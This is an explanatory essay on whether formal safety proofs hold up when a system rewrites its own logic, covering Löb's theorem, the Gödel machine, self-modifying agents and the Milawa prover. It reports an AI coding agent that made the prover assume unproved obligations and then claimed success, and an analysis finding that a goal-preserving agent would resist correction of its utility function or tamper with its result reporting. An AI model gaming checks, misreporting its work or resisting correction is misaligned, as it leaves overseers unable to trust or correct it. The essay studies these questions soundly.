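# Do safety guarantees survive when an AI system replaces its own logic?

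## What a safety proof covers and what a system can replace

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine has a stated property. Engineers use it where testing is too weak, because a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. The proof is about a mathematical model of the program or machine. People or programs write it in a formal language, starting from axioms and applying fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker then checks each line.

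A system that can rewrite itself can rewrite the parts that its safety proof covers. In the most radical design, the Gödel machine, a program may change anything in itself, including its axioms, once it has proved that the change is worth making. A guarantee here means a theorem that a system has a stated property, together with the theorem's assumptions. A successor is the system that exists after a rewrite, or a new system that the old one builds. Whether the guarantee still holds for the successor depends largely on what the theorem was about.

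### A controller for a water tank

A tank overflows if it holds more than ten litres. Once a second, a controller reads the level x and sets the net flow f into the tank, in litres per second, where a negative f drains it. The controller may set f anywhere in the range −1 ≤ f ≤ 10 − x. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) develop this controller for any maximum level and any interval between readings, and prove that the level always stays between zero and the maximum.

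Suppose the upper limit is ten litres, readings are at most one second apart, and the controller reads a level x of at most 10. After t seconds, where t is at most 1, the level is x + f·t. Since f is at most 10 − x, this is at most x + (10 − x)·t, which cannot exceed 10. The level is therefore still at most 10 at the next reading, where the same argument applies, so a tank that starts at or below ten litres never goes above ten.

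A formal proof of this requires a formal system, which consists of a language, axioms and inference rules. The language has symbols for level, flow and time, and for words such as "and", "if" and "for all". The axioms are sentences accepted without proof, and here they include the laws of arithmetic and a statement that the level changes at the rate f. One example of an inference rule is the rule that leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. Someone can check a proof line by line without knowing anything about water.

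The symbols also have an intended interpretation, in which x is the level in the actual tank. A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true in the intended interpretation. Soundness is the stronger property. If the inlet valve leaks and the level rises faster than f, the axiom about the flow is false, and the system may well have a false theorem ("the level never exceeds 10"). But the system is still consistent, because its axioms describe a possible tank, even though they don't describe this one.

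A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold. For the tank, this includes the sensor, the valve, the controller's code, the compiler, the processor and the equation for the water, which ignores disturbances in the pipes. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" if the real system departs from the model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base of a verified operating-system kernel, the core program on which all other software on a computer depends. The developers assume, among other things, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, that 1,200 lines of start-up code do their job, and that the hardware works. They also assume that the axioms of their logic are consistent and that their prover checked this particular proof correctly, and they consider these two assumptions by far the least likely to cause trouble.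 That seems right for a kernel that stays as it is, but these are the two items that change when a system replaces its own logic.

The statement of the theorem is also part of the trusted base. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI coding agents write and verify a collection of security software, with 49,280 machine-checked proof obligations. In one module, the agent swapped two fields in the recipe for deriving encryption keys. Every obligation passed because none concerned the order of the fields. The first encrypted packet then failed against an independent implementation. The equivalent in the tank example would be a valid proof that the level stays below 10 when the tank's rim is at 9.

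### The fact, the proof and the gate

People who speak of a "safety proof" may mean any of three things, and replacing the logic affects each of them differently.

The controller is safe because of how the water, valves and code behave, and it would be safe even if no one had proved it.

The proof is a list of sentences that counts as a proof only within a particular formal system. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that provability is always relative to such a system. Without the axiom about the flow, the same list would no longer be a proof, although the tank would be just as safe.

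A gate is the running code that accepts or rejects a proposed change. Suppose the tank's controller may install new control code whenever the code comes with a proof that it keeps the level at or below 10, and the gate uses a proof checker to verify that proof. The tank's future behavior then depends on which code the gate accepts, and that depends on the checker's logic. If that logic includes even one false axiom, the gate may accept code that floods the floor.

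A theorem can cover all future runs of a system, whatever code is in charge. For example, if a tank has an overflow pipe at the ten-litre mark, wide enough for the largest possible inflow, we can prove that the tank will never fill past that mark. The proof doesn't depend on the software, so if the theorem is true, it stays true whatever logic the controller later uses, even one in which the theorem can't be proved or even stated.

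A theorem about the present code does not cover the code that replaces it. In *Modeling and Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems with Hybrid Active Objects*, Kamburjan, Mitsch and colleagues (2019) describe two controllers for a tank that fills or drains at half a litre per second. The first monitors the level continuously and reverses the flow at 3 and 10 litres. They prove that if the tank starts between 4 and 9 litres, it stays between 3 and 10. The second reads the level only at intervals of under a second, and it reverses the flow at 3.5 and 9.5 litres because the level can change between readings. Suppose an upgrade adopted the second controller's periodic readings but kept the first one's thresholds. At a reading of 9.9 litres the inlet would stay open, and nine-tenths of a second later the level would be 10.35. The theorem would still be true of the first controller, but that controller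 would no longer be running.

The desired guarantee for a self-modifying system is that every piece of code the gate ever accepts will keep the level at or below 10. Its coverage falls between that of the overflow pipe and that of a proof about a single program. Because it is a theorem about the gate, it covers successors that nobody has thought of yet, but only as long as the gate stays in place or is replaced by an equally good one.

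### What a system can replace

The smallest change is to replace the proof checker with another, perhaps faster, one for the same axioms and rules. The logic stays the same, but a bug in the new checker could let an invalid proof through. *Pre-QED* (2026) counts the OCaml compiler, the operating system and the hardware among the things that must work for Rocq, a widely used checker, to give reliable results. Replacing the compiler can therefore also amount to replacing the checker.

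A system can also replace its axioms, and adding one is the easiest way past a gate that requires proof. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations for an encryption module, it inserted a command that makes the prover assume them, then reported success. Human review caught this. Philipp's instructions then forbade the trick, and the agent excluded stretches of code from proof instead. Some added axioms are legitimate. The verified cryptography in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) relies on axioms about processor instructions, which its developers copied carefully from the manufacturers' documents. The checker accepts both kinds of axiom without distinguishing between them.

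A bad inference rule can do as much harm as a bad axiom, and it is harder to notice. For example, somebody might give the tank's gate a rule that lets it conclude "the level is at most 10 at every step" from "the level was at most 10 at each of the first million steps". The rule would give the right answer most of the time, but not always. A system can also remove a rule, such as proof by contradiction. Some old theorems may then lose their proofs, but no new falsehoods become provable.

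The deepest thing a system can replace is its ontology, the objects, states and predicates it uses to describe the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists "ontological crises" among the open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. In such a crisis, an agent may discover that its model, or even its goal, uses a different ontology from the real world's. Suppose the tank's controller adopts a better physical model, which describes the water by mass and temperature and has no variable for the level. The sentence "the level never exceeds 10" now has no meaning in the system until someone translates it. The natural translation, "the mass never exceeds ten kilograms", is right for cold water but wrong for hot water, because ten kilograms of water at 80 °C take up about 10.3 litres and would push the level above 10.

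Whether a system would choose to make such changes is a separate question. An agent is reflectively consistent if, after examining its own design, it would choose to keep it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, treat this as a test of rationality, on the grounds that a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory, which picks the act with the best causal consequences, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will not take a small sum beside the box. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both, because its choice can no longer affect what is in the box, and finds the box empty. It would have changed itself into an agent that leaves the small sum if it had been given the chance before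 the prediction.

Safety and reflective consistency do not imply each other. A tank controller that aims to deliver as much water as possible, with the ten-litre limit added as a separate check, is safe today but would have a reason to delete the check if it could edit its code. A controller whose only aim was to flood the building would, in ordinary circumstances, keep its design indefinitely. Demski and colleagues add that a desirable property rarely persists by itself, and that arguing it will persist requires knowing a good deal about the rest of the agent.

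### Never, always-eventually, from some point on

The form of the claim also affects how much of the logic has to be right. We now assume that the controller measures water in tenths of a litre and time in whole seconds, so it has finitely many choices at each step.

"The level does not exceed 10 at any step" is a never-claim. It has the form "for every n, a checkable fact about n holds". For any given n, one can check the level after every permitted sequence of n choices. Logicians call a claim of this form a Π₁ (Pi-1) sentence. If it is false, some finite run is a counterexample.

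"Whenever the level is below 3, it is back at 3 or above at some later step" is an always-eventually claim, with the form "for all x there is a y", or Π₂. The controller with the proof above does not satisfy it. Its rule allows a flow of zero forever, so the tank could stay empty without ever overflowing. No finite record can refute the claim, because the tank may still refill later. If the claim includes a deadline, such as "back at 3 or above within sixty steps", it is a never-claim again, because one can observe a missed deadline.

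The claim "after some step, the level stays between 4 and 6 for good" has the logical form "there is an n such that for all later m", which logicians write Σ₂ (Sigma-2). A finite record can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

Engineers call a claim that something never happens a safety property, and a claim that something always eventually happens is, roughly, a liveness property. They often want both. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) sets out one property of each kind for a vehicle that follows a series of waypoints.

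If a consistent formal system with basic arithmetic proves a never-claim, the claim is true of the model. Suppose the system proves that the level never exceeds 10, but some run of, say, 5,000 steps takes it above 10. The system can calculate that run step by step, so it also proves that the level exceeds 10, which is a contradiction. So when the logic is in doubt, relying on a proved never-claim requires knowing only that the axioms do not contradict one another, not that they are all true.

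### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Ideally, the system would prove its own consistency or, better still, its soundness before anyone relies on it. Two theorems of mathematical logic are obstacles to such a proof.

Let T be a formal system that contains enough arithmetic; Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, will do. Numbers can code sentences and proofs, so "T proves P" becomes a sentence of arithmetic: there is a number that codes a proof of P in T. Write it □P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions that Löb formulated for Peano arithmetic:

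1. If T proves P, then T proves □P. A proof is a finite object, and T has enough arithmetic to verify it.
2. T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. One joins the two proofs and adds a line.
3. T proves that if □P, then □□P. This is the first condition again, this time as a theorem inside T.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is this: if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a logic textbook, introduces the proof with an old joke argument that resembles it. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume it is true. Then the conditional holds and its "if" part is satisfied, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is the original sentence, so that sentence is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because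 the language of arithmetic cannot define "true". It can define "provable", however, and Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. T proves that S implies (□S → P), by the choice of S.
2. By the first condition, T also proves that this implication is provable: □(S → (□S → P)).
3. Using the second condition twice to move the box inward, T proves that □S implies (□□S → □P).
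4. By the third condition □S implies □□S, so T proves □S → □P. In words: if S has a proof, so does P.
5. The supposition was that T proves □P → P. Joining this to the last step, T proves □S → P.
6. But "□S → P" is equivalent to S. So T proves S.
7. By the first condition, T proves □S.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves P.

For the tank, let P be "the level never exceeds 10". By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can already prove P. There is one such statement for every sentence P, and together they make up the soundness schema of T. If T is sound, all of these statements are true, but T can prove only those whose P it can also prove. This is a problem for any system that would accept a successor on the ground that the successor acts only on proofs from the same axioms.

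According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. The theorem dates from 1931, before Löb's, but it follows from Löb's in a few lines. T is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1, which is written "not □(0 = 1)". Because T refutes 0 = 1, this is equivalent in T to "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", which is the soundness schema with 0 = 1 as P. If T proves this instance, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

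The unprovable sentence, that no number n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, is itself a never-claim, like the one about the overflowing tank. A weaker system, with fewer axioms than T, cannot prove it either. Even if T could prove its own consistency, the textbook notes, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

Gödel's theorem also yields a formal system that is consistent but proves something false. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost everyone does, it cannot refute the new axiom, so adding the axiom creates no contradiction even though the axiom is false. Suppose a tank controller responds to each request for water by searching for a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and opens the inlet only when it finds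 one. The new system proves that every request eventually gets water. A gate using that system would therefore accept the controller on a valid proof, but no request would ever get water. The claims the system proves about what the tank will never do, such as exceed a level of 10, are still true.

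## The Gödel machine: a program allowed to rewrite its own axioms

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) introduced the Gödel machine, a program that stores its solver, axioms, inference rules and gate as data in memory. It can overwrite any of them once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to Gödel's sentences about their own provability, because the machine has to prove things about itself.

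### How the machine works

The Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that runs once for T steps, where T may be unknown. It reads inputs from its environment and writes outputs to it. Its initial software has two parts, which take turns running. The solver deals with the environment and can use any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for software with higher utility. The usual utility function u is the expected total reward from now until the end of the run. For a water-tank controller, the reward might be one point for each litre delivered, minus 100 points for an overflow.

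The searcher works in a formal system with six kinds of axiom:

1. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
2. Reward axioms state what inputs, outputs and computing time are worth or cost.
3. Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They may fix the response exactly, or only name a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
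4. Mathematical axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols.
5. Initial-state axioms list what the memory holds at step 1, including the program itself.
6. Utility axioms define u.

The program can contain the complete description of itself that the fifth kind of axiom requires, even though this looks circular. Schmidhuber uses the same trick that lets some programs print their own source code.

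The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, because going through all proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof. It gives each program a share of the time according to a probability P fixed in advance. In round i, a program with probability P gets 2^i × P steps, if that is at least one step. If one of these programs could find a proof in n steps, the searcher takes at most a constant multiple of n steps. The constant may be enormous, but the machine may also improve the searcher's code.

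These small programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory. Such a record becomes a theorem without being derived.

Along with the proof, the small program writes a candidate piece of software, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The aim is to prove a "target theorem" about some future time t₁:

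utility if switchprog takes over at t₁ > utility if the machine carries on as before

When a proof ends in a line of this form, a checking routine confirms that t₁ has not passed, waits until then, and hands control to switchprog. Switchprog may then overwrite everything except the clock and the input register, which belong to the hardware. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes the design as a "proof-carrying gate", although it is unusual in that the first program to pass through the gate may remove it.

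The proof doesn't require an exact value for either utility. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile, whatever the total reward turns out to be.

### Why one proof is meant to cover every later rewrite

Schmidhuber's main result is the Global Optimality Theorem. It applies to any utility function that a formal language can express and assumes that the axioms are consistent. Whenever the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, starting switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

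The argument depends on the fact that a machine that "carries on as before" keeps searching and will make any switch the search later leads to. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already includes the value of every better candidate the machine would otherwise have found. If the search would find a much better one within minutes, waiting would be worth more than switching now, and the target theorem would be false. "Globally optimal" thus means only that switching is worth more than waiting for this searcher with these axioms. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never reach.

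The left-hand side, the utility of starting switchprog, also depends on everything that happens afterwards, including the rewrites that switchprog and its successors make. Suppose a rewrite speeds up the tank's controller but leaves behind an unreliable searcher, which will wreck the controller a year later. The wreck lowers the utility of switching, so the target theorem may well be false. Schmidhuber gives this answer to readers who asked what stops later changes from being destructive. The machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, counting all the later changes that change makes possible. The machine therefore needs no separate proof about improving the improver, or the improver of the improver.

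However, a successor does not have to keep requiring a proof before each rewrite. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete its proof searcher because searching takes time away from that action. After the first switch, the whole guarantee may therefore depend on a single proof from the original axioms, and nothing left in the machine could catch a mistake in those axioms.

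Löb's theorem may also make such proofs hard to find when switchprog keeps a searcher that acts on whatever it proves from the same axioms. The Global Optimality Theorem doesn't help, because it covers only switches for which the machine has found a proof.

### New axioms and new goals

Schmidhuber writes that the machine might modify "its very axioms to speed things up". It might prove that it should replace or supplement the original axioms with theorems derivable from them. Suppose it takes 400 lines to derive from the tank's axioms that a certain valve setting is safe. If the machine makes that conclusion an axiom, every later proof that uses it is 400 lines shorter. Everything that follows from the new axioms already followed from the old ones, so if the old system was consistent or sound, the new one is too.

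An axiom that the old ones do not imply is harder to adopt. Switchprog can physically write anything into the list of axioms, but the machine must first prove from the old axioms that the result has higher utility. Usually this means showing that proofs which use the new axiom will lead to good actions, which is difficult without a proof of the axiom itself. But the machine only has to prove that adding the axiom is useful, not that the axiom is true, so in unusual cases it could adopt a false one. For example, if the environment axioms imply that somebody will pay a large sum for the insertion of a false axiom that the machine never uses, the machine can prove that inserting it raises utility.

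Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, for example because its axioms are too weak. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) identifies this as the limit of the whole design, since the machine may act only on what follows from its initial axioms. One candidate it would normally have to ignore is the statement that its own axioms are consistent. If they are, the statement is true and would allow new proofs, but by Gödel's second theorem it does not follow from them.

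Schmidhuber adds that humans cannot do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. That seems too quick, because people often adopt new assumptions based on evidence. A tank's owner who sees water dripping from a closed valve can add an axiom about leaks without deriving it from the old ones. The owner might be mistaken, and the machine's rule protects against such mistakes.

The machine may also change its utility function and the form of the target theorem, but only if the new versions are provably better according to the old ones. It therefore can't install a utility function that assigns huge rewards for nothing, because the current function still evaluates the switch.

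This rule protects the utility function, but it protects a safety limit only if the utility function includes it, and even then enough extra reward can outweigh the limit. In the tank example, the machine earns one point per litre and loses 100 for an overflow. Suppose a rewrite would deliver two more litres over the machine's life and add a 1% chance of one overflow. The expected gain is 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the rewrite would score higher than carrying on unless further search could find something better. The original controller may have had a proof that the level never exceeds ten litres. After the rewrite, its successor would have no such proof, even though the machine had followed its rules exactly. Schmidhuber also allows utility functions that rate the worst case instead of the average. With such a function and an overflow penalty larger than any possible reward for water, a rewrite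 that might cause an overflow would score lower than any alternative that could not.

### Is consistency enough?

One step in the proof of the Global Optimality Theorem requires that the target theorems the system proves are true, but the proof assumes only that the system is consistent. Schmidhuber argues that if the present switchprog were not the best choice, the searcher would be unable to prove that switching is better, "assuming consistency". But a consistent system can prove false sentences, as Peano arithmetic does with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

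Consistency is enough when the machine's life has a known, finite length and the axioms correctly specify the hardware and every response of the environment. Both sides of the inequality in the target theorem are then numbers that a long enough calculation would produce. A consistent system cannot prove the wrong inequality, for the same reason that it cannot prove a false claim that something never happens, even if one of its purely mathematical axioms is false.

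This protection can fail if the machine's life is unlimited, as it does for the controller that opens the inlet only after finding a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Suppose the machine's axioms include the same false statement, and finding the contradiction would immediately raise the total reward to its maximum. The machine could then prove that no alternative is better than abandoning the tank to search for the contradiction. Schmidhuber offers a relaxed version of the target theorem, in which switching only has to be at least as good as carrying on. Under that version, the machine could switch, and it would then never receive any more reward, although its axioms would still be consistent.

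False axioms about the world do damage even if the machine runs only briefly. A controller that leaves room for one more litre in a water tank might cope with a leaking inlet valve. But if the axioms rule out leaks, the machine could prove that filling the tank to the brim delivers more water without an overflow, and replace the controller with one that does this.

An observation can make the machine's system inconsistent if one of its axioms is false. Suppose the axioms include a false one about a valve and imply that the level sensor must read 9.2, but it reads 9.3. The machine records the reading as a theorem, which contradicts the axioms. It can then prove a target theorem for any switchprog, and the optimality theorem no longer applies because it assumes consistency.

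Schmidhuber's remedy is to treat both the environment and the hardware as probabilistic. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach, because physical hardware makes errors. If the axioms give a prediction a probability below one, an observation that goes against it does not contradict them. But the axioms may still be wrong. If the environment axioms allow only distributions in which valves don't leak, the machine will go on calculating expected rewards as if none leak, no matter how many readings it collects.

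The same issue comes up when the machine replaces its hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a hundred-year lifetime that spends ten of those years building itself a faster computer. The original hardware axioms describe only the old computer. To prove anything about the new one, the machine must derive its behavior from the environment axioms, so those must also be correct about computer chips. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) maps a self-improvement scheme for language models onto the Gödel machine to transfer the optimality guarantee to it, but the guarantee would still depend on true axioms.

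### Do goals survive without the proofs?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, leave out the proof searcher and ask what an agent would do if it could change itself in any way. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and its own policy or utility function for the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay, so total utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

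Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it will do so depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function that it will have at that moment. It types the command and expects the maximum of 10.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if its policy could not change. It sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it may type it by accident.
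- A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, and it foresees how the command would change its play. An agent that is content with any position would play badly and lose games, so the realistic agent leaves the command alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so choosing a successor that would act worse after any observation would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent doesn't do that. The result covers only situations the agent actually reaches. It also assumes that neither utility nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend directly on the modifications.

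In theory, the Gödel machine has both features of a realistic agent. It judges the switch by its present utility function, and its axioms about hardware and initial state let it reason about what its successor will do. But the theorem preserves the agent's goal whether it is good or bad. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct its utility function, and might turn off its own value learning. Their chess agent could also leave its utility function untouched and tamper with the program that reports who won.

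The theorem also requires a perfect optimizer, which no real system is. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this requirement to allow an agent whose choice at the start falls short of the best attainable value by at most a small amount ε. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent may therefore turn itself into one that loses as much as ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

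With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the initial error is 1% of the maximum of 10. By step 21 the possible loss has grown to about 0.8, and from step 45 on it is the full 10. By then the agent may be doing nothing of value, although its total loss measured from the start is still at most 0.1. An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within ε of the best in every situation never loses more than ε.

Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. A perfect optimizer whose utility function is off by at most ε at every step can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), but this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, with or without self-modification. Such an agent never adopts a successor that it considers worse, so the initial error does not build up. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs about the environment or too steep a discount. These limits are all worst cases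 in a model where no human corrects the agent, and an actual agent might do much better.

A Gödel machine starts with a solver that may be far from optimal, and it accepts any rewrite that it can prove is better than continuing unchanged. This makes it closer to the imperfect agent of Tětek and colleagues than to the perfect one of Everitt and colleagues. If its utility function discounts the future, a proved improvement may still leave the distant future in a poor state. Schmidhuber's usual utility function adds up the rewards of a whole life without discounting, so a late loss counts as much as an early one. This removes the source of the exponential growth in losses, but the proofs must then cover the machine's entire remaining life.

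### How far the implementation got

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, worked on an actual Gödel machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, interviewed him about it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). By then he had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can read and change its own source, its variables and its record of unfinished function calls. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program on an average desktop computer had about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine that ran it.

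Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the full Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". He was trying to encode Sleight's rules for executing code inside a program that Sleight was running, so that the program could prove things about its own behavior. He named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical hurdle. It was also unclear how well automated theorem provers would work, since they usually rely on the assumption that their subject does not change, and here the subject would include the running prover. He did not expect that the machine's makers could simply start it and wait. He thought they might have to spend a lot of time with it, test it now and then as schools test children, and correct it where necessary.

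Later systems have mostly given up the proofs. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) lists several successors, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, that still modify themselves but replace proof with empirical or learned improvement. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), practical systems built on language models test their changes because the required proofs are intractable. Better theorem provers would help, but someone would still have to supply true axioms about the machine's environment.

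## Milawa: a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker

Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find formal proofs and then checks them. It can replace its own proof checker while it runs, but only after checking a proof about the replacement. Unlike the full Gödel machine, Milawa has been built, and it has made ten such replacements in a row. Davis (2009) describes how it works and the reasons for building it in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*.

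A proof checker that accepts only the most basic steps is short enough for people to read and trust, but the proofs it needs are enormous. Accepting larger steps shortens the proofs but makes the checker more complicated, so it will probably have bugs. Davis modeled Milawa on ACL2, an established and complicated prover, and lists about 40 reasoning errors that ACL2's developers fixed between 1998 and 2009. Milawa starts with a simple checker and uses it to verify more powerful ones.

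### The first checker and the switch command

Milawa's logic is about whole numbers, symbols and ordered pairs of these. Most functions a user defines in the logic also run as Lisp programs. The first proof checker is one of these functions, so Milawa can both run it and prove theorems about it. Davis and Myreen (2015) put its length at 800 lines in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. It is part of the kernel, the 1,700-line core program that decides what Milawa accepts as a theorem.

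Replacing the checker takes three steps:

1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic and proves that it always finishes.
2. The user writes a proof of the new checker's "fidelity claim", and the current checker accepts this proof.
3. The user enters the command "switch". If the kernel has accepted the fidelity claim as a theorem, it uses the new checker for all later proofs.

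The fidelity claim is roughly that for anything the new checker accepts as a proof, there is a proof of the same conclusion that the first checker accepts. The claim always refers to the first checker, even if Milawa has switched checkers several times. It also covers every possible list of axioms and earlier theorems, so it still applies after the user defines more functions.

A switch replaces only the checker and leaves the rest of the kernel in place, including the rule that requires a fidelity claim, whereas a Gödel machine may delete its own gate. But a switch can make Milawa useless. Davis and Myreen point out that installing a checker that rejects every proof would be perfectly safe. Its fidelity claim is true because it never accepts anything, but Milawa could then prove no new theorems.

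### An example with one new rule

Two of the first checker's rules are enough to show how a fidelity proof works. One rule allows the line "not A, or A" at any point, for any sentence A. The other, called cut, leads from "A or B" and "not A, or C" to "B or C". The first checker has no rule for swapping the two sides of an "or", so a swap takes two extra lines:

1. A or B (already proved)
2. not A, or A (first rule)
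3. B or A (cut, with A in the place of C)

Suppose a new checker accepts everything the first one accepts and also allows a swap as a single step. To verify the swap, Davis writes a function called a builder, which takes a proof of "A or B" and adds lines 2 and 3. He then proves that the result has the form of a proof, that its conclusion is "B or A", and that the first checker accepts the result if it accepted the original proof. Anyone could then convert a proof with swaps into one for the first checker by applying the builder at each swap.

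Moore stresses in *Milawa* that Davis only has to prove that the long proof exists, not generate it. This saves time. Many other provers let people write elaborate proof-finding programs but require those programs to justify every result in basic steps each time they run, whereas Milawa justifies the program once.

Suppose someone proposes a rule that infers "A" from "A or B". The new checker would then accept a proof of 0 = 1 from the true statement "0 = 1 or 0 = 0". The first checker accepts no proof of 0 = 1, so the fidelity claim is false. If Milawa's logic is sound, the claim has no proof and the kernel refuses the switch.

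### Why Löb's theorem does not block the switch

It might seem more natural to ask for a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Write Old(P) for "the first checker accepts some proof of P" and New(P) for "the new checker accepts some proof of P". The two possible requirements, for every sentence P, are then:

- Soundness: if New(P), then P.
- Fidelity: if New(P), then Old(P).

Suppose Milawa could prove the soundness statement, "if New(P), then P", for every P. Milawa can also prove that the new checker in the example accepts every proof the first one accepts, which gives "if Old(P), then New(P)". Together, these imply "if Old(P), then P". By Löb's theorem, Milawa could then prove every P, including 0 = 1, so only an inconsistent system could approve the new checker in this way.

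The fidelity statement avoids this problem because it never goes from "P has a proof" to "P". If the new checker is the same as the first, the statement is "if Old(P), then Old(P)", which is trivial. For the swap rule, the statement is a fact about adding lines to finite lists of symbols.

Milawa still goes from "P has a proof" to "P", because the kernel adds P to its list of theorems when the new checker accepts a proof of P. The program takes this step, but no theorem inside the logic justifies it. The step is justified if the first system is sound, which people have to establish in some other way. Switching checkers preserves whatever reason they had to trust the first one but doesn't add to it.

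This is enough for a theorem prover, but may not be enough for an agent. With a fidelity proof, a water-tank controller would know that its own system can prove safe any action its successor proves safe. But Löb's theorem would still be an obstacle if the controller tried to conclude in advance that all such actions really are safe. Fallenstein and Kumar later worked on this harder problem in higher-order logic.

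### When consistency is not enough

If a consistent system proves a never-claim, the claim is true, even if some of the system's axioms are false. The fidelity claim has a different form, "for every x there is a p", so a consistent system can prove it even when it is false.

This can go badly wrong if the system is Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent." An inconsistent system proves everything, so the extended system proves that every sentence has a proof from its axioms. It can therefore prove the fidelity of any checker for proofs from those axioms, even one that accepts everything. Suppose the gate of a tank controller used this system and allowed switches like Milawa's. Before the switch, any code the gate accepted as keeping the level at or below 10 would do so, given a correct model of the tank. After a switch to the checker that accepts everything,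 the gate would accept code that floods the floor.

Davis's builders offer some protection against this. A builder makes it possible to prove the stronger statement that whenever the new checker accepts x, the first checker accepts the builder's output for x, which has the same conclusion as x. If the builder always finishes, anyone can check this for a given x by running the programs. The statement is then a never-claim, and a consistent system proves it only if it is true. But Milawa's kernel requires only the weaker claim, so the switch is safe only if the logic is right about more than never-claims.

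### Eleven levels

Davis calls the first checker Level 1 and the last Level 11. Level 11 is really a theorem prover, because one step of a Level 11 proof can stand for a series of automatic searches and simplifications.

Davis first used Level 11, without trusting it, to find proofs that every level is faithful to Level 1. Relying on Level 11 to check these proofs would be, as he puts it, like asking someone "Do you ever lie?", so he had the program translate each proof into a form an earlier level could check. Level 1 checks the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checks the proof about Level 3, and so on. Since Level 2 is faithful, anything it accepts about Level 3 also has a Level 1 proof, and the same argument applies to each later level. Trusting Level 11 therefore requires trusting only Level 1 and the program around it.

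Milawa uses intermediate levels because a direct Level 1 proof about Level 11 would be far too large. Even the proof about Level 2, which adds only 26 simple rules, involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. The whole series has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 gigabytes.

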